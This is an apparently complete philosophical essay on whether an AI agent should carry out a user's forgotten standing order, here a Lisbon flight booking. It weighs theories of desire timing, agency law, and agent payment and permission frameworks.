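Bruckner also denies that his view requires causes to work backwards in time. Choo reports that Bruckner compares desires with shootings. A shooting becomes a killing only if the victim later dies of the wound, yet the death does not alter the bullet's path. Similarly, whether a prediction of a sea battle tomorrow is true today depends on what happens tomorrow. On this account, the booking changes nothing that happened in the spring and determines only whether the user's desire in April was one that would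 be satisfied.

Choo thinks this proves too much. Suppose that in 2025 Eve wants to be pregnant in 2026, and that she will be. If her desire is satisfied in 2025 because it is already true that she will be pregnant, then we could just as well say that it was satisfied in 1999, when it was already true that she would have the desire and be pregnant. Choo asks why a truth about the future should be enough for the pregnancy but not for the desire. Dorsey's view suggests that the two differ because a benefit must come when the thing appeals to the person, and Eve's pregnancy did not appeal to her in 1999. That explains the difference, but it does not show that anyone can benefit before getting what she wants.

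Bruckner thinks some objections to his view rest on hedonistic intuitions, and that the view is innocuous once people understand it. It is innocuous in that it does not imply the user felt any different in April, but it matters more if someone uses it to justify spending her money in November.

### For the sake of the person who wanted it

Chappell's *Locating the benefit of future-directed desires* (2013) offers a way to make the time-of-desire view less mysterious. He doubts that benefits need dates at all. If we do date them, he suggests asking whether the event is desirable for the sake of the person as she was when she had the desire or as she was when the event took place. He thinks it is clearly the former, because she is the one who wanted it. So the November trip would be desirable for the sake of the user as she was in the spring.

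On this account, the booking does not affect the past. People do things for the sake of someone's earlier wishes, and the earlier date only identifies whose wishes they are acting on. Dorsey similarly distinguishes when a good event happens from when it is good for someone. On his view, the weekend happens in November but is good for the user in the spring.

Chappell's suggestion also makes it clearer who loses. In the comments below the post, he considers someone who wants an event to happen at one time and wants it not to happen at another. He accepts that the event is good for one of the person's temporal stages and bad for the other, so there is a real trade-off between them. In the Lisbon case, the trip would be for the sake of the user in the spring, but the user in November would lose €80 and a weekend.

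But the suggestion doesn't show that the trip benefits anyone. Chappell offers it to desire theorists who already want to count desires about the future. Dorsey, in a comment, agrees that it is a reason not to place the benefit at the time the desired thing happens, but notes that a concurrentist could accept it too. A concurrentist can say that things are desirable for the sake of the person who wants them, and add that she must still want them when they happen.

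### Benefits during the trip

The philosopher H. E. Baber places the benefit at the time of the object, so the trip would benefit the user while she is in Lisbon. Baber thinks we are better off for having got what we wanted, even if getting it leaves us unsatisfied. This fits the desire theory's technical sense of "satisfied", and it is natural to say that a good thing happens to someone when she gets it. Baber accepts that people can therefore benefit after they die. Bradley reports her view that if a journal accepts her paper after her death, she will benefit at the moment of the decision. The abstract for a University of Oxford talk, *Past Desires and Well-being*, describes Baber as counting past desires that were not conditional on their own persistence, and sets out to show that desire theorists must reject this view.

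Eden Lin's *later-time view*, which Lin calls "asymmetrism", gives the same result for Lisbon but handles other cases differently. It places the benefit at whichever comes later, the desire or its object. Forcehimes (2019), in *Asymmetrism and the Magnitudes of Welfare Benefits*, explains the view with two examples. In one, you wake up hoping that you thanked the host after last night's speech, and you did, though you had no desire to at the time. If this benefits you, it does so this morning. In the other, you hope today that a journal will accept your paper tomorrow, and it does, but by then you have lost the desire because of a bout of depression. If this benefits you, it does so tomorrow, because there is no acceptance to benefit from until then.

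Besides the all-conditions-met principle, Lin appeals to the principle that if someone is receiving a benefit now, there should be no chance left that she will turn out not to have received it. In April, it was still possible that the fare would never fall below €90, so it was uncertain whether the user would go to Lisbon. On Lin's principle, she could not have been benefiting from the trip then. This is a good reason to prefer the later-time view to Dorsey's, provided that the future is open in this way.

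Both Baber's view and Lin's imply that the trip benefits the user at a time when it doesn't appeal to her. As Choo describes it, Lin responds that one could make an even stricter demand, that nothing benefits a person unless she wants it at the time it happens. Dorsey must reject that demand, since it would rule out any benefit from the November trip. Lin argues that if desire theorists can reject this stricter demand while still holding that good things must appeal to a person, they can also reject the demand that she have the desire at the time she benefits.

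Choo replies that the two demands are not equally justified. We require a good thing to appeal to someone so that she cannot benefit from it while she is alienated from it. That gives a reason to require the desire at the time of the benefit, but no obvious reason to require it at the time of the event. Choo seems right. A defender of Baber or Lin can still say it is enough that the trip once appealed to the user, but then it is harder to explain why a theory should require appeal at all.

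According to Forcehimes, Lin defends the later-time view as the best option for desire theorists who think people can benefit when a desire and its object never overlap, but he stays neutral between it and concurrentism. Choo reports that Lin treats these as the two most plausible answers. In *Philosopher Spotlight*, Lin (2021) rejects the idea that well-being is entirely a matter of satisfied attitudes, partly because of what it implies about newborn infants. He still finds it plausible that something like satisfying desires or achieving goals is one good among several, so the timing question matters on his own view too.

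### How large the benefit would be

Forcehimes' main objection concerns the size of the benefit. On the later-time view, a benefit starts once a person has had a desire and what she desired has come about. It ends when she no longer has the desire and what she desired is no longer the case, or when she dies. Forcehimes considers two ways to measure the benefit, both based on the strength of the desire.

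One measure sets the total benefit by the strength of the desire and spreads it evenly over the period. Suppose that from Monday to Wednesday you want, with a strength of 12, your country to lead the all-time Olympic medal table. Your country takes the lead on Tuesday and loses it at the end of Friday, so you gain 3 units a day for four days. If you had died at the end of Wednesday, you would have gained 6 units a day for two days. Forcehimes finds it hard to believe that your death would make your Tuesday better. This measure also breaks Lin's principle about chance, since the size of Tuesday's benefit depends on how long the benefit will last.

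The other way is to count the full strength of the desire on every day of the period. Forcehimes reports that Lin leans towards this measure, with reservations. For a three-day trip to Lisbon and a desire of strength 5, it gives 15 units. Under concurrentism, a user who goes in May and wants to be there throughout also gets 15 units. The measure therefore implies that losing all interest in the trip makes no difference to how much good it does her, which is hard to believe.

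Forcehimes himself describes a five-year-old who reads about space travel and forms a very weak desire, of strength 1, that humans not be alone in the universe. In the example, humans are not alone, so her desire is satisfied. She gains over 25,000 units of welfare if she keeps the desire until she dies at seventy-five, and just as much if she drops it the next day and never thinks of it again. The digest of Lisbon flats raises the same problem. If the user wanted it to keep arriving for years but lost interest after a month, each later week's digest would be as good for her as the ones she had looked forward to.

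A defender could say that the benefit shrinks after the desire has gone. The benefit would then depend on more than how strong the desire was, and the defender would need to explain why it shrinks but doesn't disappear. If it shrinks because the trip no longer appeals to the user, a concurrentist will ask why any of it remains.

### Spring and November together

In *Desire satisfaction, death, and time*, Purves (2017) argues that some events benefit a person only at a *fusion*, a single time made up of separate parts. Choo explains the idea with two of Purves's examples. A class that meets on Mondays and Fridays takes place over both days taken together, and a football match takes place over two halves with a break between them. In the same way, the trip would benefit the user only at the time made up of the months when she wanted it and the days when she is in Lisbon, not during either part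 alone.

This view has the advantage of placing the benefit at a time that includes both the desire and its object. The user does not benefit in April from a trip she has not taken, or in November from one she no longer wants. Purves also thinks the view respects Bradley's principle that how good a time is for someone depends only on what happens at that time. He uses the same idea to address a similar problem, which is when death is bad for the person who dies.

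Choo doubts that the user has the desire at the combined time. He thinks that someone who enjoyed only the first half of a match did not enjoy herself over both halves taken together. And if having a desire during one part is enough for having it during the whole, then lacking it during the other part should be enough for lacking it during the whole, so the user would both want and not want the trip at the combined time. Purves could reply that a combined time takes on some features of its parts and not others, but would then need a rule for which ones. Choo is also puzzled by the claim that the benefit belongs to neither part, since a class that meets over two days has a part on each day.

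The fusion view has an odd implication for ordinary questions about how someone is doing. If a friend asks the user in December whether she had a good spring or a good November, the trip counts towards neither, and it counts only if the friend asks about both periods together.

### Benefits without dates

Someone who finds all of these dates implausible can deny that the benefit has a date. Dorsey describes a view he calls "concurrentism lite", on which satisfying any desire benefits a person, but the benefit occurs at a particular time only if the desire and its object overlap in time. The November trip would then benefit the user, but at no particular time. Dorsey thinks this view leaves too many benefits undated, because so many desires concern the future. Choo objects to a similar view on the ground that it would be odd for some benefits to have dates and others not, and the same objection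 could be made here.

Harry Silverstein and others avoid that second problem by holding that it makes no sense to ask when something is good for a person. On their view, the trip to Lisbon is good for the user but not at any particular time, and this is no reason to doubt the benefit, because the same is true of everything that is good for her. Choo objects that people constantly ask how someone's day was, and that social scientists measure how well-being changes over time. A defender could reply that such questions are about mood or enjoyment, which do occur at particular times. But the defender would then have to give up the idea that well-being itself can rise and fall, which most people would be reluctant to do just to show that the trip benefits the user.

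This is still the least awkward position for someone convinced that the trip benefits the user, because it doesn't require the benefit to occur in a spring that is over or on a weekend she doesn't care about. But it gives no independent reason to believe that the trip benefits her. Someone who thinks Gary gained nothing from his posting to Japan will think so whether or not benefits occur at particular times.

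### What past selves are owed

Even if the trip does not benefit the user now, she might owe something to the person she was in March. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that someone whose values change should think of herself as a group of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the group. In his view, she must give some weight to her future selves, because her choices affect them, and to past selves whose sacrifices put her where she is now, because she owes them gratitude. Pettigrew leaves open how much weight each self should get.

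Typing an instruction is hardly a sacrifice of this kind. It took the user a minute in March, and in November it gave her only the prospect of a ticket she doesn't want. Pettigrew has in mind choices such as whether to adopt a child or emigrate, where a person's earlier efforts may have shaped her whole life.

The case changes if she gave something up for the trip. Suppose that in May she turned down a weekend in Porto with friends to save her money and vacation days for Lisbon. In November she has both because of that sacrifice, and she may feel ungrateful to her earlier self if she spends them on something else. That is a reason for her to consider going, though she could reasonably decide that a new sofa was worth more. The agent would have trouble weighing the sacrifice for her, because the instruction it saved in March does not mention Porto.

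### What a question could cost her

Suppose that before paying, the agent asks the user whether she still wants to go. Checking in this way before acting on an old instruction is called re-confirmation. She realises that she doesn't want to go, and cancels. Most people would say that the question saved her €80, but if any prior-desire view is right and her wish was unconditional, it also deprived her of a benefit. On the time-of-desire view, her spring now goes less well than it would have, and the 1,000 units in the earlier calculation fall to zero. She won't notice this loss, and she might not have noticed the benefit either if the agent had gone ahead without asking.

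It would be strange to conclude that she should go to Lisbon to improve her spring. Dorsey considers a person who strongly wanted yesterday to play the organ today, but now slightly prefers not to. If he should do whatever makes his whole life go best, and playing would make yesterday go much better, then he should play, which seems wrong. Dorsey replies that prudence may require us to care only about present and future benefits. He imagines choosing between keeping a book of knock-knock jokes to read tomorrow and sending it back in time to his twelve-year-old self, who would laugh at it more. Someone who cares more about his future than his past would keep the book, but that would be no reason to doubt that laughter was good for him at twelve.

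If Dorsey's reply is right, the user loses something by cancelling but has no reason to mind. He thinks the same limit could apply to people who act for someone else's good, which has an odd result for agents. In March, an agent concerned for the user's good would have a reason to make sure the trip happened, because that would benefit her then. By November that benefit would be in the past, so the agent would no longer have any reason to complete the booking for her sake.

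Baber and Lin cannot use this reply. On their views, the benefit of the trip is still in the future when the agent asks, so the user would lose it by cancelling. Dorsey notes that, on a view like Baber's, the organist has a decisive reason to play for the sake of his well-being today. The user would likewise have a reason to fly to a city she has lost interest in, and if her past desire was strong enough, that reason could outweigh the €80. Anyone who finds this conclusion absurd has a further reason to reject their views.

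The question might instead make the user want to go after all, if she reads the word "Lisbon" on her phone in a wet November. She would then want the trip while taking it, so even a concurrentist would agree that it benefits her.

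## The case that permission matters more than benefit

On a third view, whether an agent should proceed depends on whether the user still permits it to act for her, regardless of whether finishing the task would benefit her. An agent about to pay for a flight therefore doesn't need to wait for philosophers to agree on whether the trip would do her any good. Brokers, lawyers and other people who act for clients have long worked under rules of this kind.

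### Authority in the law of agency

The law of agency applies when one person, the principal, and another, the agent, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under her control. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which summarises the American rules, an agent has *actual authority* if, at the time he acts, he reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that she wants him to act that way.

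For the Lisbon booking, the relevant time is November, when the agent pays, so it isn't enough that the user wanted the trip in March. But the agent only has to reasonably believe that she still wants it, and it may base that belief on her March order if nothing has happened since to undermine it. The agent therefore keeps its authority even if she has lost interest without telling it.

Courts judge consent by outward signs. Kleinberger (2011), in *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs*, gives the example of Henry II of England, who asked in frustration whether anyone would rid him of Archbishop Thomas Becket. Four barons overheard him and killed Becket. Kleinberger treats the barons as Henry's agents even if Henry never wanted the killing, because they could reasonably interpret his words as consent. If Henry's words could authorize an act he never wanted, a user's instruction can still authorize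 an AI agent to act after the user has stopped wanting the result.

Authority also covers steps the user did not mention. Under a section of the Restatement reproduced by Open Casebook, an agent may do what is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when it decides how to act. The Lisbon agent may therefore choose a seat without asking. But if it learned after booking that the user had lost interest, the March order would no longer authorize it to pay for an airport transfer.

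In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015), who was the Restatement's Reporter, regards an agent as an extension of the principal. The agent has to interpret its instructions in light of what the principal would wish at the time. Some other people with duties of loyalty act as substitutes, using their own judgement about someone's best interests. If the Lisbon agent booked or refused to book because of its own view of what was good for the user, it would be acting as a substitute, which she never asked it to be.

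These rules do require an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit. But the more specific duties of loyalty mostly stop the agent from serving itself or someone else at her expense, for example by taking payments from a third party. The American Law Institute also lists duties to follow the principal's lawful instructions and to stay within the authority she has given. None of these duties calls for the agent to override her because it thinks it knows better what is good for her.

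These rules apply to AI agents only by analogy. Kleinberger notes that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, even when it serves as an intermediary. The law of agency therefore doesn't settle who should bear the €80 if the booking was a mistake. It is still a useful standard of conduct because it addresses the same problem, acting for someone who is absent and may have changed her mind.

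Under the legal test, the agent's authority depends on whether the user wants the trip when the agent pays for it, whereas under concurrentism, the benefit depends on whether she wants it while she is in Lisbon. If she still wanted the trip when the agent booked it but lost interest a week later, the agent acted with full authority even though, according to concurrentism, the trip did her no good.

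### How authority runs out

The simplest way to end an agent's authority is to tell the agent. The Lisbon user has not done this, but under the American Law Institute's rule on changed circumstances, authority also ends when the agent should reasonably conclude from events that she would no longer assent.

Suppose the agent also sorts her mail, and in October she wrote to a friend that she had lost interest in going to Lisbon. A human assistant who had read that message could hardly claim in November to believe that she still wanted the flight. An assistant who had the message but ignored it might have no better defence, because the rule covers what the agent *should* have concluded as well as what it did conclude.

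Time can have the same effect. According to USLegal's *Duration and Termination of Agency*, authority with no fixed term lasts for a reasonable time. A Connecticut court held in 1969 that this depends on factors including the nature of the act, how formal the authorisation was, and how likely the principal's purposes are to change. These factors count against the Lisbon booking. She typed the order in a minute, eight months have passed, and people often change their minds about holidays. But courts presume that an agency continues until enough time has passed to defeat the presumption, and whoever claims that it has ended must prove it. A fare watch doesn't expire after a fixed number of months, so someone would have to argue that this one had lapsed.

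A power of attorney, the document by which one person authorises another to handle her affairs, works differently. The Maine Legislature's *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority* provides that the agent's authority continues however much time has passed, unless the document says otherwise. If the authority has ended but the agent doesn't know this and acts in good faith, the agent's acts still bind the person who granted it. An agent that had never opened the October email would be safer under this rule than under one based on what it should have concluded.

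It makes sense for a formal grant to last longer, because people sign such documents expecting them to last, sometimes even after they can no longer renew them. A typed request to watch fares looks more like an informal errand. But as companies attach signatures and consent boxes to standing instructions, users may end up granting something closer to a power of attorney for a task they thought of as an errand.

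The airline's position is different. An agent whose actual authority has ended may still have *apparent authority*, which lasts as long as the other party reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the agent may act for her. DeMott writes that a principal's consent "continues to lurk" and can bind her to a transaction she would by then prefer to avoid. This protects sellers, who cannot know what she now wants. Kleinberger recommends asking whether someone is an agent for the purpose of a particular consequence. On this approach, the airline may be entitled to keep the user's money even though the agent should not have spent it.

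### Where benefit and authority come apart

Authority depends on what the agent has reason to believe, while benefit depends on the user's actual attitudes and on which theory of well-being is true. An agent can therefore have authority to do something that doesn't benefit the user, or lack authority to do something that would.

| | The trip benefits her | The trip does not benefit her |
|---|---|---|
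| The agent has authority | The fare falls in April and she goes in May, while she still wants to | She has lost interest by November, the agent has no sign of this, and concurrentism or Choo's view is right |
| The agent lacks authority | The agent knows in November that she has lost interest, but a prior-desire view is right | The agent knows in November that she has lost interest, and concurrentism or Choo's view is right |

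An unauthorised act can benefit someone, whether or not one accepts a prior-desire view. Suppose the user is as keen as ever in November, but the fare falls only to €95. She told the agent to book under €90, so paying €95 would exceed its authority, even if she would have a wonderful time and think the fare cheap. Most people would want the agent to ask first. They might forgive it afterwards for not asking, but they would not want it to treat its price limits as suggestions.

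The strongest reason for putting permission first is that an agent guided only by benefit might carry out an instruction the user has cancelled. If Baber or Lin is right, a strong enough past wish could make the trip good for the user overall, even after subtracting the €80. An agent acting for her good would then have a reason to book the flight even though she had told it not to. A philosopher could accept either view of well-being and still object to the booking, because the money and the weekend are hers to use as she likes. An agent guided by concurrentism could make the opposite mistake and drop an order because it predicted she would stop caring about it.

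Permission is also easier to check than benefit. A developer can specify what counts as an order, a price limit or a cancellation, but can't program the correct answer to the timing question while philosophers disagree about it.

People are entitled to make choices that do them no good. If someone wants to pay for a trip out of stubbornness, we don't think a travel agent should refuse to sell them the ticket. This suggests that permission matters for some reason besides people usually being the best judges of their own good. If that were the only reason, an old permission would lose its force once it was clear that the user would gain nothing.

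This reply works better for choices the user is making now than for one she made in March and forgot, because in November she isn't insisting on anything. If she gains nothing from the trip, her old permission explains why the agent did not wrong her by booking it, but it doesn't make the booking worthwhile. Permission is therefore more convincing as a limit on what agents may do than as a reason to do everything it allows. An agent that can't tell whether she has lost interest has a further reason to book, since she may be relying on it to do so.

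The difference between benefit and authority hardly matters for the digest of Lisbon flats, because receiving an unwanted issue does the user little harm. The view that permission comes first is most useful where an agent spends money, sends messages in the user's name or does something else she can't easily undo.

### Limits signed in advance

Payment systems need a record of permission that strangers can check. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a published specification for purchases that agents make, records permission in mandates. A mandate states what an agent may do for the user, within what limits and until when. Under version 0.2, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the Lisbon order would work roughly as follows.

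1. In March, the agent drafts two *open* mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. They set limits, such as a return flight to Lisbon for under €90, without naming a particular ticket.
2. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen run by ordinary software with no language model in it, shows the user these limits and obtains her signature. The protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker, so it does not let the agent handle this step.
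3. The signed mandates include a cryptographic key that ties them to her agent, so that another program can't use them. They can also carry an expiry date.
4. In November, the airline sends a signed offer. The agent fills in *closed* mandates for that exact ticket and price, signs them with its own key, and presents them along with the open ones.
5. The airline checks the purchase against the user's limits, and the company that supplies her payment details checks the payment. If either check fails, the agent receives an error and the sale stops.

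After a successful purchase, the agent may not use the same open mandates again. This prevents it from buying a second ticket the next time the fare falls. The protocol also has a direct mode, in which the user sees and approves the final purchase herself, so she would have to look at the November ticket before she was charged for it.

The specification recommends setting the expiry to the shortest period that will let the agent complete the task. For concert tickets that go on sale on Friday, this might be a day. The advice is less helpful for a fare watch, because the fare might not fall below €90 until the following year, so even the shortest sufficient period could be very long. The user would have to decide how long she wants the agent to keep trying. A simple limit such as "by the end of June" would have prevented the November booking.

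### What a signature proves

The checks in AP2 compare the purchase with limits that the user approved earlier. If they succeed, they show that she agreed in March to a flight at this price and that nobody has altered the terms since. They don't show that she still wants the flight in November, because the mandate stays the same even if she changes her mind after signing.

This permanence makes the mandate useful in a dispute. The *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes combining mandates and receipts into a record of the transaction that no party can later deny. If the user complained to her bank that she never agreed to buy the ticket, the airline could produce the record and would probably deserve to win. But the record would be irrelevant if she complained that the agent should have noticed she had lost interest.

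The signature is still some evidence of what she wants, because people often still want what they wanted a few months ago. That evidence weakens over time, but the cryptographic check gives the same result until expiry. An agent that treated a valid signature as proof that the user still wants the result would therefore be most overconfident about its oldest instructions.

A developer could reduce this problem within the protocol, which allows new kinds of limits as long as they come with a rule for checking them. For example, a new limit could require fresh approval for any purchase made more than sixty days after signing. The airline could check this as easily as it checks the price, by comparing dates and looking for a second signature.

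### A new permission for each run

AgentBound, a proposed control layer for agents, separates the user's long-term permission from permission for a single run. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) calls the long-term permission a *standing delegation*. It identifies the agent and sets the most it may do, how often it may run and when the permission expires. The agent cannot act on this permission alone. Each time the agent is due to run, the system uses the standing delegation to create a *task delegation*, a short-lived permission for that run only.

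Before creating a task delegation, the system fetches the latest version of the user's "constitution", a signed set of rules for the agent's behavior. If she had added a rule in September against booking travel before Christmas, it would apply to the November run without her finding and editing the Lisbon order. This is an improvement over a permission whose terms never change after she signs it.

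AgentBound then checks whether the delegation covers each proposed action, whether the constitution allows it, and the website's description of its effects, including whether they can be reversed. Each check can permit the action, deny it or send it for review, and the strictest result applies. A user's approval can meet a requirement for review, but it can't authorize an action that the delegation doesn't cover.

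Kaul and colleagues define the failure they want to prevent with a short formula. Let α be an action, let R(α) be the result of the ordinary permission check, and let I be the set of actions that fit the owner's intent. The failure occurs when

R(α) = valid and α ∉ I

The agent has permission to do something its owner does not intend. They have in mind an attacker who manipulates the agent into doing it, but a lapsed goal can produce the same result without an attacker. To describe that case, we need to add dates to the set I. The Lisbon booking belongs to I(March) but not to I(November), while R gives the same answer in both months.

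AgentBound would not catch this change by itself. The system fetches the rules the user last signed, and someone who has stopped wanting a trip without noticing won't have signed a new rule about it. In November it would fetch the same constitution as in March, and the booking would pass. She could protect herself with a general rule that any order more than three months old needs her approval, but only if she had thought about forgotten orders in advance. Kaul and colleagues have designed tests for the system but have not yet reported results, so it is also unclear how well the checks work in practice.

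### Older instructions in OpenAI's Model Spec

Permission also depends on how the language model interprets old instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version dated 27 October 2025) describes how the company intends its models to behave. Under its rules, an earlier instruction no longer applies if a later message from the same person contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant, for example by changing the context.

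When the model can't tell whether a user has changed the subject, it should lean towards assuming that the earlier context is still relevant, where this is plausible, while considering common-sense cues such as the time between messages. Courts similarly presume that authority continues until enough time has passed. Neither approach sets a fixed period, so the model or the judge has to decide how much time is enough.

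The rule works better for conversations than for standing instructions. In a conversation, the user's next message often shows that she has moved on. The user who planned the Lisbon trip sends no later message about it, and a drop in the fare restarts the model. The only remaining cue that she may have moved on is that eight months have passed since March. Under this rule, an instruction can therefore stay in force simply because the user has forgotten it and so never mentions it.

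Other parts of the document favour more caution. OpenAI wants its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, to ask clarifying questions where appropriate, and to take extra care with actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse. Buying a flight eight months after the user asked for it depends heavily on the assumption that they still want it, and cheap fares are often non-refundable.

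### An order to ignore a later change of mind

Permission is harder to interpret if the user told the agent in advance to ignore a later refusal. Suppose she wrote in March, "I always lose interest in trips before I go. Book it anyway, even if I tell you not to." In November the agent asks whether to book the trip, and she says no. Both instructions are hers, and she gave the first because she expected to give the second.

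Derek Parfit imagined a more serious case, in which a young Russian nobleman expects to inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants, but fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he begs her to. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. She may feel that she owes it to the young man to refuse, and that the older man cannot release her from her promise.

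Under the American Law Institute's rule on agency, a principal can end an agent's authority by telling the agent, even if they had agreed otherwise. The main exceptions are powers that protect someone else, such as a lender's power over property that secures a loan. A person can also grant authority that continues if she loses mental capacity. People can therefore plan for a time when they can't decide for themselves, but while they are able to decide, they can generally withdraw an agent's authority.

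Pettigrew's view that the present self decides for a person's past and future selves also supports this case. The user was entitled in March to decide what to do in March, but by November the decision belongs to her present self, who will pay and travel. Any gratitude she owes her earlier self might be a reason to keep to the plan, but she can give weight to what that self wanted and still make the decision herself.

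Still, there is some reason to follow the March order. Running one's own life includes making plans that hold through a bad week, and someone who knows she always backs out may be right to distrust her mood in November. Agents that ignored all such orders couldn't help people who want to stick to a decision.

The agent can respect part of the order by treating signs of lost interest differently from a cancellation. If she merely stops mentioning Lisbon or leaves travel emails unopened, she is behaving as she predicted, so the agent has less reason than usual to think she would no longer agree to the booking. If she says "don't book it", the agent should stop, though it could first remind her of what she wrote in March and ask whether she is sure, as long as it accepts her answer. If she had wanted a stronger commitment, she could have bought a non-refundable ticket in March, when she was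 willing to pay for it.

The case is harder when the user has good reason to fear her later wish, as when a gambler tells an agent to block transfers to betting sites. If she later asks for a transfer and the agent refuses, the refusal does her little harm and she may be grateful afterward. But the agent's reason for refusing would then be to protect her from harm, which goes beyond the question of permission. The Lisbon user, who decided to stay at home, needs no such protection.

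### The norms of an assistant's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) gives a different argument for looking beyond benefit. It criticises the common assumption that AI systems should aim to satisfy people's preferences, arguing that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values and that maximising a single quantity ignores values people may be unable to compare. It proposes instead that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate and agree on them.

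Under this approach, the agent handling the Lisbon booking can ask what a good assistant would do, instead of weighing the user's wish in March against her indifference in November. An assistant whose employer asked for a cheap flight in March, and who found one in November, would probably mention it before paying. That is sensible even if the assistant has no opinion on whether satisfying old desires benefits people.

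However, whether an agent should check before acting depends on its role. A stockbroker with an order to sell at a certain price should usually sell when the market reaches it, and a client might be furious if the broker stopped to ask while the price fell again. The Lisbon order also names a price and tells the agent to act when it is reached. But a holiday takes up the user's own time and depends on her enthusiasm, so a good assistant would check that she still wants it. An AI agent that handles both kinds of order would need to know which role it is playing.

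Human roles also depend on conditions that AI agents may not share. A personal assistant who sees an employer every day can notice a change of mood without asking, and can bring up the flight in conversation. An AI agent handling dozens of standing instructions would have to interrupt its user about each one, and frequent interruptions are a burden. Its role may therefore need a norm that human assistants haven't needed, such as letting old orders expire unless the user renews them.

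These norms could be difficult to negotiate because airlines, shops and companies that earn a commission on their agents' purchases all gain when an agent completes a forgotten order. Users who have forgotten their orders would gain from stricter rules, but they are unlikely to ask for them because they don't know they have anything to cancel.

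## When a goal counts as given up

How much the November booking helps the user depends partly on whether she still wants what she wanted in March. The example so far has assumed that her wish faded, but people stop mentioning their plans for many reasons, and sometimes they still want the result.

Imagine five versions of the user. Each gave the same order in March and has told the agent nothing since.

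- She has forgotten the order but would be pleased if someone reminded her.
- She went to Lisbon in June, on a trip her sister booked.
- She started a new job in September and has no leave to spare, although she would still love to go.
- She thought it over in the summer and decided that a long weekend was not worth a flight.
- She lost interest without deciding anything.

The table shows what each position implies if her March wish was not conditional on lasting.

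| Since March | Does she still want the trip? | Concurrentism and Choo's view | Prior-desire views | Permission first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgot the order | Yes | It benefits her | It benefits her | The agent may book |
| Went in June | No, she has had it | No benefit | No further benefit | The agent may book unless it should know about June |
| New job | Yes, but she wants to keep her leave more | A benefit, but not worth the cost | A benefit, but not worth the cost | The agent may book unless it should know about the job |
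| Decided against it | No | No benefit | Some benefit | The agent may book unless it should know about her decision |
| Lost interest | No | No benefit | Some benefit | The agent may book until signs or the passage of time suggest she has lost interest |

The last column varies least because authority depends on what the agent has reason to believe. The other columns depend on whether she still has the desire, which can be hard to say even with full knowledge of her life.

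### Forgetting the order without giving up the goal

People want many things they are not thinking about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ben, who wants new skates for two or three months before he gets them. During that time, the desire only occasionally affects what he thinks, feels or does. Philosophers call a desire *occurrent* while it has such effects and *standing* while it does not.

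A user can forget the instruction she typed in March and still want to see Lisbon, which may be why she lingers over a colleague's photographs of the city. She might also remember the instruction but no longer want the trip. Mariqueo-Russell describes people who forget that they want to pay off a credit card before the fines begin. They feel nothing about it while they have forgotten, but it would be odd to conclude that they have stopped wanting to avoid the fines.

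Some philosophers think that only occurrent desires are real, and that a standing desire is just a disposition to form one. An objection in the encyclopedia is that we use standing desires to explain what people do. For example, Nora notices an unfamiliar tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen because she already wanted to know what tea was available there.

This dispute hardly affects what concurrentism implies about the trip, because the user will be thinking about Lisbon while she is there. It matters more on the time-of-desire view. The earlier total of 1,000 units assumed a desire of strength 5 on each of 200 days. If only occurrent desires count, and she thought about Lisbon on 20 of those days, the total falls to 100. The dispute also matters for the digest of Lisbon flats, because someone who likes having the list available rarely thinks about it. Most of the issues she leaves unopened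 can therefore benefit her only if standing desires count.

Reminding the user of the trip and seeing whether she is pleased may not show that she had a standing desire for it, because the reminder might create a new wish instead of reviving the old one. A concurrentist need not care which has happened, as long as the user wants to be in Lisbon when she gets there. The difference matters a good deal on the time-of-desire view, because it determines whether the months in between count as time when she wanted the trip.

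### Trips already taken, put off or rejected

The user who went in June stopped wanting to go because she got what she wanted. *Desire and Satisfaction* (Shaw, 2019) contrasts this normal way for a desire to end with others, such as taking a pill that removes one's appetite. Wittgenstein similarly argued against Bertrand Russell that if a punch in the stomach takes away my wish for an apple, it doesn't follow that I wanted the punch.

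In March she wanted a few days in the city, and she has now had them. A second trip cannot satisfy that wish again, and the time-of-desire sum already includes it as fulfilled. She would benefit from going back only if she had a new wish to do so. But the agent's order is still open, because her sister, not the agent, made the June booking.

The user with the new job still has her wish, but she now has a stronger one that conflicts with it. Chappell draws this distinction in *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post about a theory of desire by the philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley. They had suggested that an ordinary desire, such as wanting Bob to be happy, is conditional on his happiness not having terrible consequences, such as a billion deaths. Chappell replies that he would still want Bob to be happy, and would be sorry if he weren't, but would want even more to avoid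 the deaths. In the comments, Bradley agrees that this is the better description.

The user will be sorry to miss Lisbon, so she has not given up the goal of going. It would be a mistake for the agent to book the flight in November, but it would also be a mistake to delete her instruction, since she might be delighted with a cheap fare in the spring.

Deciding against a trip doesn't always remove the wish for it. Suppose a user does lose the wish, because she has come to think flying somewhere for a weekend is wasteful. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls this a change of mind, meaning a change of view about what is worth wanting. He thinks people can usually ignore a desire they have lost in this way, because it rested on a judgement they now reject. The exception is when they think their judgement has got worse.

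Prior-desire views don't automatically discount wishes a person has rejected. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, objects with the case of a permanently unconscious man who for years wanted doctors to prolong his life no matter what, but changed his mind last year. If a desire counts for more the longer someone has it, his older wish outweighs the newer one. That is hard to accept, and defenders of these views would do well to say that rejected wishes don't count.

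This amendment would not affect the user who lost interest without deciding anything, because she hasn't rejected anything. Parfit points out that we can care strongly about only a few of the many things worth caring about, and that our concern can move from one to another without our thinking the new one more worthwhile. A prior-desire view is therefore most plausible for her, among the users who no longer want the trip.

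### "Book it if I still want to go"

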